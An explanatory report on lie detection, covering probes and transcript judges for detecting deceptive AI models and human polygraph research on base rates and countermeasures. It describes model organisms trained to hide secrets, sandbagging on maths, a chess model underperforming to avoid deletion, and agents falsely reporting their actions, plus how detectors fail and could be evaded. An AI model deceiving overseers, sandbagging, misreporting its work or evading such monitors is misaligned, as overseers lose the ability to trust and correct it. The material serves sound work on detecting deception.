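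The researchers checked whether the organisms had just memorised this routine by setting new tasks in which the secret mattered indirectly. One task was to translate a sentence into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms used the intended gender in 60% of cases on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one. Other organisms, whose secret was that they underperform on maths questions in English, reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. These results are decent evidence that the organisms believed their secrets, though well short of proof.

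The researchers then questioned the organisms about their secrets. They mixed in control questions that the organisms could answer honestly, such as whether the organism knew the user's age. The figures below are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
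| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The chain-of-thought monitor did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. However, the researchers had kept only replies whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, which favoured any detector that reads the reasoning.

The Apollo probe has a much better AUROC than balanced accuracy on trained lies because its threshold was set on ordinary requests and did not suit questions about a model's secrets. Lies still tended to score higher than honest replies. An auditor could do somewhat better by calibrating the threshold on suitable honest replies, but the detector would still be mediocre.

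One possible reason the detectors do so much worse here is that model organisms lie without an instruction to deceive in their input. When a model is prompted to lie, that instruction is in the text it processes, as it was in the probe's training examples, so a probe can do well by detecting the instruction.

To check this, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the secret about the user's gender in a prompt, without any training. The "did you lie?" probe worked well on these lies (0.85), so its drop on the organisms probably comes from the training. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were near chance even on the prompted model, so these two detectors seem to have trouble with this kind of lie whether it comes from training or a prompt.

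Real dishonesty could be easier or harder to detect than the dishonesty in these 13 organisms, which come from two closely related models and a single training method. It might emerge at any stage of training and leave different traces. None of the organisms was trained against a detector, and such training might teach a model to evade it.

### New kinds of lie

An auditor won't know in advance what kind of lie a model might tell, so a detector has to work on kinds it was not built for. Liars' Bench is meant to test this, using seven datasets of 72,863 lies and honest replies that four open-weight models wrote. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions were close to guessing on most of the datasets at the usual 1% threshold.

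A language model reading the transcripts did best on the benchmark overall, but it failed on a dataset in which models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The lie is often "I do not know the answer", which an honest model also writes when it doesn't know, so the transcript doesn't contain enough information to tell the two apart.

Hopkins and colleagues thought earlier detectors might have failed because they had learned from artificial examples. They collected about 200,000 examples from models in 12 settings. In one, a chess-playing model learns that its developers will delete it if its rating goes above 1,200, and then picks a bad move. The researchers trained Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types to answer "did you lie?" about their own transcripts, and tested them on the other half.

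On the types of lie in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the question without training. Neither longer training nor combining more datasets closed the gap. How well training carried over depended on surface similarity between the types of lie. Training on one kind of false claim of inability helped with the chess example, where the model also feigns weakness, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

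The researchers offer several explanations, one of which is that some of the "lies" may not have been lies. In one setting, worked examples teach the model that a star marks the correct option. The researchers then put the star on a wrong option, and the model picks it and gives a plausible explanation that never mentions the star. They labelled this a lie, but the model may not know why it chose that option. If so, it is making up a reason in good faith, and training could not teach it to report a lie it isn't aware of.

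### What probes detect instead of lies

von Klinski and colleagues looked for the reasons why probes fail. Their role-play experiment, in which three models answered factual questions in and out of persona, produced 8,916 responses. Most of the eight existing probes they tested seemed to do well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But every false answer came after a persona prompt and every true answer after a neutral one, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt.

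They therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt and scored them again. They also built tests that separate truth from features that usually accompany it. In one, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", ignores the formatting instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for some of the probes.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Brackets test |
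|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| The researchers' own examples | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A score far below 0.5 means the probe usually rates the true answer as more deceptive than the false one. In the brackets test, these probes mostly detected whether the model had followed instructions. Models normally follow an instruction to be honest, so in many training sets the honest answers are also the obedient ones.

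Some of the failures under the persona prompt depend on whether a falsehood told in role-play counts as a lie, but the failures on the brackets test do not, because that test involves no persona.

The researchers' own probe shows that better training data can help. To separate obedience from truth, they included questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. The probe's perfect score on the brackets test is expected because they designed the training data to remove that problem. Its score under the persona prompt is more impressive. But there are probably other false cues that nobody has found yet. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe passed all the tests for known cues but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

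Al Zami and colleagues found a similar problem with wording. They built detectors from the difference between a model's activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. One of these, based on characters who deny what they know, flagged 88% of the lies in the hazardous-question dataset, but also 95% of the honest replies that said "I don't know". In effect, it was detecting claims not to know, and it scored well overall because few of the honest replies in that dataset made such claims.

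### What the favourable results show

Some recent results look much better. Hopkins and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B, a large model, whether a transcript contained a lie, and it reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with no special training. Asking about "the AI in this conversation" worked better than asking "did you lie?", perhaps because a model playing a role tends to stay in character.

This shows that a capable model can recognise many lies from the text alone, but not that it can detect a well-hidden belief. In some settings, the system prompt included an explicit instruction to lie, which makes the lie trivial to spot for any reader who sees that prompt. The labels also came from GPT-5, another language model judging the same transcripts, so the score partly measures whether two models agree on what counts as a lie. On small samples, GPT-5's labels matched a human's in 60% to 100% of cases,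 depending on the type of lie.

Aletheia's Quest, a contest with two public test sets, gives a better idea of what a determined team can achieve. The organisers' basic transcript judge averaged 0.96 on the easier set but was close to guessing on the harder one. EleutherAI's judge averaged 0.93 across both. Adding access to the models' internals raised this to 0.945, and most of the gain came from asking the suspect model to assess its own conversation as if it were an outside auditor. The organisers' probes averaged between 0.57 and 0.64.

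Teams could submit a new detector every 30 minutes and see how it scored, so these figures probably overstate how good the winning detectors are. The final ranking used ten datasets that the teams had not seen. Al Zami and colleagues later tested an ordinary probe, trained on pairs of instructions, on the eight they could access. Its average AUROC was 0.78, which would have placed it fifth among 30 entries.

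EleutherAI also questions how long transcript judges will keep working. Most of the lies in the contest were factual claims that a judge could check without understanding the model's goals. An AI agent that has spent days on a research project could mislead people without making a false statement, by leaving out an experiment or weighing the evidence unfairly, and a judge that knows less than the agent may not notice.

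A model's activations may help detect lies that can't be identified from the text alone. Al Zami and colleagues collected the replies from Llama 3.3 70B that were worded exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. They built a detector by comparing the model's activations on questions it could answer with those on questions nobody could answer, such as unrecorded details of real places, with the same denial inserted after each question. The detector separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.79, and a similar one reached 0.84 on a Mistral model. The method barely worked on Qwen and failed on Gemma, though the Gemma sample had only 34 lies.

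This suggests that some models carry a usable trace of what they know even while denying it. But the margin is small, because on the Llama replies, one in forty random directions through the activations scored 0.73 or higher. Six detectors were also tested across the benchmark with a strict threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. None caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

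## Why are most alarms false when lying is rare?

When few of the people tested are lying, even a small false positive rate can produce more alarms from honest people than from liars, because there are many more honest people. How often an alarm is right depends on the test's sensitivity, its false positive rate, and the base rate, which is the share of those tested who are lying about the matter in question.

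### How to work out what an alarm means

Suppose an agency tests N people and a share p of them are lying. The test has sensitivity s and false positive rate f.

- There are pN liars, and the test flags psN of them.
- There are (1 − p)N honest people, and the test flags (1 − p)fN of them.

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that a flagged person is lying. It equals the number of flagged liars divided by the number of all flagged people, and N cancels out:

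PPV = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. It is often easier to use with odds. Dividing the flagged liars by the flagged honest people gives

odds of lying after an alarm = p / (1 − p) × s / f

An alarm therefore multiplies the odds that someone is lying by s/f, whatever those odds were before. If a test catches 80% of liars and flags 16% of honest people, s/f is 5. For someone with an even chance of lying, an alarm raises the odds from 1:1 to 5:1, a probability of 83%. For someone from a group with one liar in 1,000, it raises the odds from 1:999 to 5:999, a probability of about 0.5%.

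### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council applied this reasoning to a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies. It assumed a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the Council's median of 0.86 for laboratory studies and higher than it expected from any polygraph in real use.

| Threshold | Spies flagged | Spies missed | Honest employees flagged | Chance that a flagged employee is a spy |
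|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

With the sensitive threshold, the agency has to investigate 1,606 people to find 8 of the 10 spies. With the strict threshold, it investigates only 41 people but finds only 2 of the spies.

The Council calls the number of false alarms for each liar caught the false positive index. Here it is about 200 with the sensitive threshold and 20 with the strict one. The Council also calculated the index for tests of different accuracy, each with its threshold set to catch 80% of liars:

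| Base rate | Accuracy index 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 208 | 452 | 634 | 741 |
| 1 in 100 | 21 | 45 | 63 | 73 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Replacing a test barely better than guessing (0.60) with a very good one (0.90) cuts the index to between a quarter and a third of its value. Raising the base rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 cuts it about a thousandfold. These figures assume that liars' scores and honest people's scores follow bell curves of equal width. The Council warns against taking the exact values literally, but expects the orders of magnitude to hold under any credible alternative assumption.

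This is why a polygraph can be useful to a detective but nearly useless for screening. Suppose other evidence gives each suspect a 50% chance of guilt, and the test has an accuracy index of 0.80 and catches half of the guilty. A suspect who fails has an 81% chance of being guilty. If an agency gives the same test to a workforce with one spy in 1,000, an employee who fails has a 0.4% chance of being a spy.

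Nobody knows the true base rate in a screening programme. The Council notes that only one major spy has been caught among the perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history, and it puts the rate of major security threats in such agencies at far less than 1%. Lesser breaches, such as telling a spouse something classified, are probably much more common.

### Two examples from AI

The numbers in both examples are invented. In the first, an AI company tests all 3,000 of its employees, 3 of whom are concealing a serious breach. The test has the same error rates as the Council's sensitive threshold (s = 0.80, f = 0.16). On average it flags 2.4 of the 3, along with 480 honest employees. The chance that a flagged employee is concealing a breach is again about 0.5%.

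In the second example, a developer runs a detector on a million model replies, of which 100 are lies. It catches 95% of lies and flags 1% of honest replies. That gives 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is correct. The detector is far more accurate than the polygraph in the first example (s/f is 95 instead of 5), but lies are ten times rarer.

### How low the false positive rate has to be

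For an alarm to be right half the time, the test has to flag as many liars as honest people, so ps = (1 − p)f. Solving for f gives

f = s × p / (1 − p)

If 1 person in 1,000 is lying and the detector has a sensitivity of 0.80, half of its alarms will be right if the false positive rate, f, is about 0.0008, or 1 honest person in 1,250. For 95% of alarms to be right, f has to be 19 times lower, about 1 in 24,000. In the example of the million replies, f would have to be about 1 in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be right.

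Even showing that a test meets such a standard is hard. A tester would have to examine about 3,750 honest people without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.0008. The laboratory experiments that the National Research Council accepted contain 3,099 examinations in total, including those of liars. Developers can collect honest model replies much more easily, but they still have to be sure that the replies are honest.

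*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) examines the same problem in detecting hidden agendas in model replies, such as covert advertising. It concludes that unless false positive rates are "vanishingly small", auditors must either accept many false alarms or miss rare manipulation. The test replies expressed the agenda openly, which should have made detection easier than in real use. Using more capable models as judges did not solve the problem.

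### Why a high AUROC is not enough

A tester looking for rare lies can only use thresholds that produce very few false alarms, and two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of the lies at those thresholds.

Suppose detector A flags 90% of lies and no honest statements, while detector B flags every lie but also 10% of honest statements. If each gives a score of 1 to the statements it flags and 0 to the rest, both have an AUROC of 0.95. But if one statement in 1,000 is a lie, all of detector A's alarms are correct, while about 99% of detector B's are false.

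The share of lies that a real detector catches can depend heavily on its threshold. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on AI agents that had falsely reported what they did in everyday tasks such as clearing an inbox. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest turns, it caught only 19% of the deceptive runs. It caught 57% when the threshold flagged 2% of honest turns and all of them when it flagged 5%, although the sample had only 37 deceptive runs.

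The detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) caught most lies at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but catching more than 99% of them required a false positive rate above 10%. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, more than a third of the detector's alarms would be correct at the lower rate, but only about 1% at the higher.

When lies are rare, most alarms would be false even with one of the best published results. On the two model organisms that denied having the same hidden goal, only one of which had it, a probe from Hollinsworth and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.995. At the threshold they chose, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a denial is a lie by about 31. If half of all such denials were lies, 97% of alarms would be right. That share would fall to 24% if 1 in 100 were lies,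 and to 3% if 1 in 1,000 were.

Test sets tend to hide this problem because they contain a far higher proportion of positive cases than a detector would encounter in use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 evaluations of systems that flag compromised or abnormally behaving AI agents. The same arithmetic applies to lie detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. When Abbasi and colleagues assumed a more realistic 2%, a detector of their own with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12 false alarms for every true one.

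They also found that the share of alarms that were right ranged from 4% to 12%, depending only on how many of the harmless cases were hard to tell from attacks. A lie detector's false positive rate can vary in the same way, which is another reason to distrust a threshold set on ordinary requests.

### Checking each alarm

The usual defence of an inaccurate screening test is that an alarm only triggers a closer look. In medicine, for example, a mammogram flags many healthy women, and a biopsy then separates them from those with cancer. The National Research Council accepts this logic but points out that the polygraph has no equivalent of the biopsy. An agency can investigate everyone who fails, but this is expensive and may be inconclusive. The Council understood that at the US Department of Energy, follow-up investigations almost always cleared employees who had admitted nothing during the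 examination. Most of those employees were surely innocent, but investigations that cleared nearly all of them could also have cleared a careful spy.

At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. These left officers effectively suspended, sometimes for years, according to a commission on FBI security that the Council cites.

For AI models, the closer look can be much quicker. One agent that Zhang and colleagues tested had to forward a return label to the user's friend, but the file was unreadable. The agent wrote its own "return label", sent that, and told the user it had sent the printable label. A reviewer can see that this is false by checking the log of the agent's actions. If each check takes five minutes, reviewing the 10,094 alarms in the million-reply example would take about 840 hours, while reviewing all million replies would take about 83,000. The detector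 therefore cuts the work by 99% even though 99% of its alarms are false, but it misses 5 lies.

Reviewing alarms only works if there is evidence to check them against. No log records whether a model has a hidden goal, so when a detector flags a model's denial that it has one, the reviewer may have nothing better to check it with than another lie detector.

### Testing the same subject again

A second test can also reduce false alarms. Suppose the AI company retests everyone who failed and investigates only those who fail twice. The National Research Council explains that if the errors of the two tests are independent, their sensitivities multiply, and so do their false positive rates. Sensitivity falls to 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, and the false positive rate falls to 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0256. The company would then flag 1.9 of the 3 guilty employees and 77 honest ones, so a flagged employee would have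 a 2.4% chance of being guilty. A third test would raise this chance to 11%, but the company would miss about half of the guilty employees.

The assumption of independence is doubtful when the second test resembles the first. An honest employee who failed because the question frightened her will probably be frightened again. If 80% of the 480 honest employees who failed the first test also fail the second, the company still flags 384 of them, along with 1.9 guilty employees. The chance that a flagged employee is guilty is still 0.5%, and the second test has cleared some of the guilty.

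Two probes trained on the same examples have this weakness too, since both may have learned to detect obedience instead of honesty. Combining a probe with a check of the agent's logs is more promising, because the two are likely to fail for different reasons.

Retesting has the opposite effect if a single failure is enough to flag someone, as may be the case when an employer tests its staff every few years. Over n independent tests, the chance of catching a liar is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ and the chance of wrongly flagging an honest person is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With the sensitive threshold, 41% of honest employees would fail at least one of three tests.

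An agency can reduce false alarms by setting a strict threshold, but then even repeated tests may miss a spy. Robert Hanssen was an FBI agent who spied for years. The Council judged that three tests over 15 years, of the kind the FBI began using after his arrest, would probably not have caught him before he did considerable damage. By the Council's calculations, a test that flags only 1% of people catches 13% of spies if its accuracy index is 0.80, and three independent tests would catch 34%. The figure for three tests could well be lower in practice, because whatever helped a spy pass the first test may help with the next.

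False alarms also accumulate when a detector checks an AI agent at every turn. Zhang and colleagues measured their probe's false positive rate per turn, and the agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If errors were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs of that length. Missed lies accumulate in the same way when a developer retests a model until it passes, which benefits the developer because each test is another chance for a lie to go undetected.

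### Testing fewer people

Testing only staff in sensitive positions produces fewer false alarms, but it does not necessarily make an alarm more trustworthy. The commission on FBI security recommended limiting polygraph tests to the personnel who could pose the greatest risk, and claimed that this minimises the risk of false positives. The Council replied that this is not strictly true, because each honest person who takes the test is just as likely to fail it.

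Testing a smaller group makes a failed test stronger evidence of guilt only if that group has a higher base rate. If the AI company picks 300 of its 3,000 staff at random, a failed test still means a 0.5% chance of guilt. If it has reason to think that all three guilty employees are among the 300 with access to the leaked files, the chance rises to 5%. If access logs narrow the search to 12 people, it rises to 62%, but most of the evidence then comes from the logs, and the screening test has become a specific-incident test. Choosing the people who could do the most harm because they have the most access does not necessarily raise the base rate, since they may be no more likely than others to be lying.

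The Council calls an intermediate case "focused screening", as with the detainees captured in Afghanistan in late 2001. A sizable proportion of them may have belonged to Al Qaeda. Interrogators could also ask about details of training camps that few outsiders knew, so they could use the more reliable concealed information test.

A similar approach may work for AI systems. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends checking interactions mainly at high-value decision points, where attempts to deceive are likely to be more common. In its example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 48% of the defence's interventions stop real attacks. If attacks are ten times rarer, the false alarm rate must also be ten times lower to achieve about the same result.

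### When lying is common

Some kinds of lying are not rare. Zhang and colleagues put nine models under pressure in simulated office and shopping tasks, using methods such as a notice from a superior that conflicted with the user's request. One of the nine, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also judged whether the reports were misleading. The share of runs judged deceptive was 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and zero for Claude Opus 5.

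If a tester could use the detector from the million-reply example (s = 0.95, f = 0.01) on these runs, about 97% of its alarms would be right for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 63% for GPT-6 Astra and none for Claude Opus 5. A developer therefore can't apply one model's figure for the reliability of alarms to another model.

These rates come from tasks designed to tempt the model, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. Some of the false reports may have been mistakes rather than lies, because the judge checked whether the record contradicted the model's claims, not whether the model believed them. Models rarely deceive spontaneously, so Hollinsworth and colleagues had to use games, instructions and disreputable personas to obtain lies for their training data.

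A tester can also raise the base rate of lying by asking a broader question. If the AI company asks its staff whether they have ever broken a security rule, many will have done so, and a larger share of those who deny it will be lying. A larger share of the alarms will then be correct, but most will concern trivial lapses, and the company will be hardly closer to finding the three people it is looking for.

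### What a pass is worth

The odds that someone is lying after a pass are

p / (1 − p) × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

With the Council's sensitive threshold, 2 of the 8,394 employees who pass are spies, so passing reduces the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,200. With the strict threshold, 8 of the 9,959 who pass are spies, so passing reduces the chance only to about 1 in 1,250. The strict test still classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but a test that passed everybody would classify 99.9% correctly without catching any spies.

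When lying is rare, almost everyone who passes is honest, mainly because almost everyone was honest to begin with. Yet the Council found that polygraph and counterintelligence officials widely believed that a person who passes is "cleared". In one set of 8,784 US Defense Department examinations, only 3% produced a significant response or substantive information. The Council calculated that if nearly all of those were false alarms, a test with an accuracy index of 0.80 would have caught only a quarter of the major violators who took it.

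A pass from a lie detector is more informative when lying is common. *The politics of deceptive borders (2019)* analyses iBorderCtrl, a system meant to detect lying travellers at EU borders. If 5% of travellers lie, 14% of those it flags are liars, and a pass reduces the chance that a traveller is lying from 5% to 1.8%. If 1 traveller in 10,000 lies, only 0.03% of those it flags are liars, and a border guard could be 99.99% sure that a traveller is honest without any test.

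## Can people defeat a lie detector on purpose?

People can defeat a lie detector on purpose, at least in the laboratory. In the main polygraph experiment, about half of the guilty volunteers beat the test after coaching, and the researchers found it hard to tell what the volunteers were doing. Similar methods have worked against brain scans. The National Research Council found no published experiment on professionally trained people, such as spies, so how well they would do is unknown.

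### Why it is possible

People can deliberately alter every signal that a polygraph records. The examiner only compares reactions to the relevant questions with reactions to the comparison questions. A thief therefore doesn't have to stay calm when asked about the safe, as long as she can produce a stronger reaction to the comparison questions.

Suppose that, on an invented scale, her reactions average 8 on the relevant questions and 5 on the comparison questions, so she fails. If she raises her average on the comparison questions to 10, she passes, although her reaction to the question about the safe hasn't changed.

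Most of the physical countermeasures in the literature work by strengthening reactions to the comparison questions. The National Research Council found no study that had tested the common belief that subjects can't suppress their reactions to the relevant questions. It also thought biofeedback, in which people learn to control a bodily process by watching a live reading of it, might produce countermeasures that nobody has yet tested.

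Drugs look less promising. A small 1981 experiment found that a tranquilliser made guilty knowledge harder to detect, but a later experiment with the same dose of the same drug found no effect.

### What coaching does to a polygraph

Honts, Raskin and Kircher (1994), in *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests*, recruited 120 people from the general public for a mock crime experiment in which 100 were guilty and 20 were innocent. The researchers taught 80 of the guilty subjects either a physical or a mental countermeasure, and an examiner then tested everyone with the techniques used in real cases. The two kinds of countermeasure worked equally well, and about half of the people who used them beat the test, with a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points either way.

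This was one of a series of experiments by Honts and collaborators. According to the National Research Council, the training in these studies was very short. Across the series, physical countermeasures generally worked better than mental ones, and combining the two probably worked best.

Coaching seems to matter more than wanting to pass or knowing how the test works. Honts, Raskin and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception*, studied 65 untrained people from four earlier experiments. Of the guilty participants, 60% said they had tried to beat the test, usually by relaxing or controlling their breathing. So ordinary accuracy figures already include many attempts by untrained people. Detailed advice is now easy to find online, but Honts and Alloway (2007), in *Information does not affect the validity of a comparison question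 test*, found that giving people this kind of information did not affect the test's accuracy.

The evidence has weaknesses. All the experiments used mock crimes, and in most of them a researcher or research assistant played the examiner. The effect in real cases could be smaller, because real examiners are experienced interrogators, or larger, because real liars have far stronger reasons to practise. Most studies recorded only whether people passed, not whether the countermeasure had changed their reactions as intended.

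The National Research Council also wanted confirmation from other laboratories, since most of the evidence for large effects came from Honts's own. Bias against the polygraph is unlikely to explain his results, though, because Honts has spent much of his career defending the comparison question test.

### Recognition tests and brain scans

The concealed information test measures recognition instead of fear, but countermeasures can still reduce its accuracy because it also relies on a comparison, between the secret item and the other items on the list. *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test* reports an experiment in which 40 people were offered money for appearing truthful, and some of those who knew the secret were trained to use countermeasures. Both the physical and the mental countermeasure reduced the test's accuracy, but the physical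 one reduced it more.

*Influence of countermeasures on the validity of the Concealed Information Test* (2016) reports more mixed results from a larger experiment, in which 60 people committed a mock crime and 20 did not. Some of the guilty used physical countermeasures, some used mental ones, and the rest used none. Countermeasures badly affected individual signals, especially sweating, but a score that combined sweating, heart rate and breathing could still separate the guilty from the innocent.

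People can also defeat brain imaging. *Lying in the Scanner* (Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2010) tested whether activity in certain brain areas could identify individuals who were concealing something. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33% when participants made tiny finger and toe movements as a countermeasure. An examiner might detect these movements by looking at the part of the brain that controls movement.

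A later study, *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests* (Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues, 2019), removed that clue. The researchers scanned 20 people while they hid their knowledge of a secret number, then again while they also used a purely mental countermeasure they had practised for only 12 trials. With the countermeasure, the AUROC for telling concealed knowledge from no knowledge fell from 0.86 to 0.71 when the researchers averaged activity over seven brain areas chosen in advance.

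Countermeasures did not significantly reduce the accuracy of whole-brain analysis. However, its accuracy was relatively low to begin with, and a sample of 20 could easily miss a moderate effect.

### Can examiners spot countermeasures?

Polygraph examiners commonly say they can tell when someone is trying to defeat the test. One early study supported this claim, but most later work by Honts and his collaborators found that examiners were bad at it. In the 1994 experiment, neither observation nor the instruments reliably revealed the subjects' attempts to do so.

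Motion sensors are the most plausible remedy, and there is some evidence that they can detect certain physical countermeasures. The National Research Council found no evidence that examiners can detect mental ones. Response times did not reveal the countermeasure in the study by Hsu and colleagues either. Volunteers took 554 milliseconds on average with it and 538 without it, which was not a significant difference.

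Examiners may be able to get better at detecting countermeasures, because each one probably leaves its own pattern in the body's responses that they could look for. The Council found no attempts to identify such patterns, and no research on whether training helps examiners.

Even a perfect detector of countermeasures would have trouble finding spies, because honest people use countermeasures too. In some of Honts's experiments, many innocent subjects said they had tried to influence the result. George Maschke says he failed an FBI polygraph in 1995 while telling the truth. He later co-founded AntiPolygraph.org, which offers an e-book about the test, according to Undark. An honest person who has read such accounts may reasonably decide to use countermeasures rather than risk her career by trusting the test.

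In the Council's example of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, if all the spies and 5% of the honest employees used countermeasures, a perfect detector of countermeasures would flag about 510 people, and only 2% of them would be spies. Several agencies told the Council that they may treat a person caught using countermeasures as if she had failed the test, which would punish about 500 honest people in this example. There is also evidence that some countermeasures make innocent people look more deceptive, so they may harm honest employees who use them to protect themselves.

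### Spies who passed

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed CIA polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 and was still spying when the FBI arrested him in 1994. Ames said that he used no special technique and that the Soviets had told him little more than to stay relaxed. If that is true, his case shows that an active spy can pass two polygraphs without any sophisticated countermeasure.

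Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about 16 years before her arrest in 2001. She passed a polygraph in 1994, reportedly after Cuban intelligence had coached her to beat it. Her case suggests that foreign services prepare their agents for polygraphs, but it can't show that the preparation worked, because she might have passed without it.

When a spy passes the test, that is decent evidence of countermeasures only if the test is good at catching spies who don't use them. Suppose half of all spies prepare, and that preparation always works. The Council's strict threshold catches only 2 in 10 unprepared spies, so 80% of them would pass too. Of the spies who passed, 56% would be prepared, hardly more than the 50% at the start. With the sensitive threshold, which catches 8 in 10 unprepared spies, the figure would be 83%.

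These two cases also don't show how often spies pass the polygraph, because nobody can count the spies who were never caught or those who never applied for a job because they feared the test.

### Why average accuracy hides the problem

If only the few people with the most to hide prepare, their success will barely affect the accuracy figures.

Suppose an agency tests 10,000 employees, of whom 500 are lying about minor lapses and 10 about spying. The test normally catches 80% of liars. Only the spies prepare, and preparation halves their chance of being caught. These numbers are invented, though the halving is in line with the 1994 experiment.

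| What they are lying about | Number of liars | Share caught if nobody prepares | Share caught if only the spies prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor lapses | 500 | 80% | 80% |
| Spying | 10 | 80% | 40% |
| All liars | 510 | 80% | 79.2% |

In general, if a share q of the liars prepare, and the test catches a share s of unprepared liars and t of prepared ones, then

average sensitivity = (1 − q)s + qt

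Because only about 2% of the people tested are spies, preparation that cuts the share of spies caught by 40 percentage points lowers the test's overall accuracy by less than one point. If the test also flags 16% of honest people, its accuracy falls from 83.8% to 83.0%. An accuracy study that uses ordinary volunteers wouldn't show even this small drop, because none of the volunteers have prepared. The Council's median accuracy index of 0.86 comes from studies of this kind.

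Highly effective preparation could even reverse the meaning of the result. Suppose a foreign intelligence service trained its spies so well that the test flagged only 10% of them, while still flagging 16% of honest employees. Failing the test would then be slight evidence that someone was not a spy.

Research on brain waves shows that a test's accuracy when nobody is trying to beat it can mislead a tester choosing between two methods. The Complex Trial Protocol is a concealed information test designed to resist countermeasures. It records a brain response called the P300, which is larger when a person recognises an item that stands out. More than a dozen studies had reported good results, but no independent team had checked them until 2016. *The first independent study on the Complex Trial Protocol* (Lukács, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) tested 60 volunteers. Of these, 46 were hiding that they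 recognised their own family name in a list, and 31 of those 46 had learned a countermeasure.

There are two ways to score this test. One compares the response to the secret item with the responses to all the other items together. The other compares it with the largest response to any single item. In earlier studies the two methods had been about equally accurate, and the second had tended to raise slightly fewer false alarms. But the first method withstood the countermeasures, while the second proved "severely vulnerable" to them. A subject can defeat the second method by making just one harmless item stand out as much as the secret one. A tester who had studied only unprepared subjects would probably have chosen the second method.

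### Making a test harder to beat

Unpredictable questions might help, because a subject who can't tell which questions matter doesn't know when to react. The Council pointed out that the difference between relevant and comparison questions may be less obvious in screening. But in the variant where the examiner tells the subject which questions to answer with a lie, that instruction reveals the difference. In a concealed information test, a guilty person always recognises the item that matters.

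In *Countering Countermeasures*, Bowman, Filetti and colleagues (2014) argue that tests are vulnerable to countermeasures partly because they show items slowly enough for people to respond deliberately. They propose showing items so quickly that most barely reach awareness. The Complex Trial Protocol may similarly get some of its resistance from keeping subjects busy with a second task. Lukács and colleagues suspected this, so they gave some volunteers a simpler countermeasure to reduce the workload.

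People have often learned to control signals that seem involuntary, so measuring those signals may not prevent countermeasures. Lies usually take slightly longer than truthful answers, but the editorial *Deception research today* describes an experiment in which a short training session made the two indistinguishable. In the 2016 experiment on the concealed information test, countermeasures affected eye movements and blinks more than they affected heart rate, breathing and sweating.

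Combining several signals has better support. Countermeasures don't affect all signals equally, so a subject who distorts one may leave another intact. The 1994 polygraph experiment found the strongest effects on the cardiovascular measures, while in the 2016 experiment sweating was more vulnerable than heart rate or breathing. Combining signals does not fully solve the problem, because the polygraph already does this and half of the coached volunteers still beat it.

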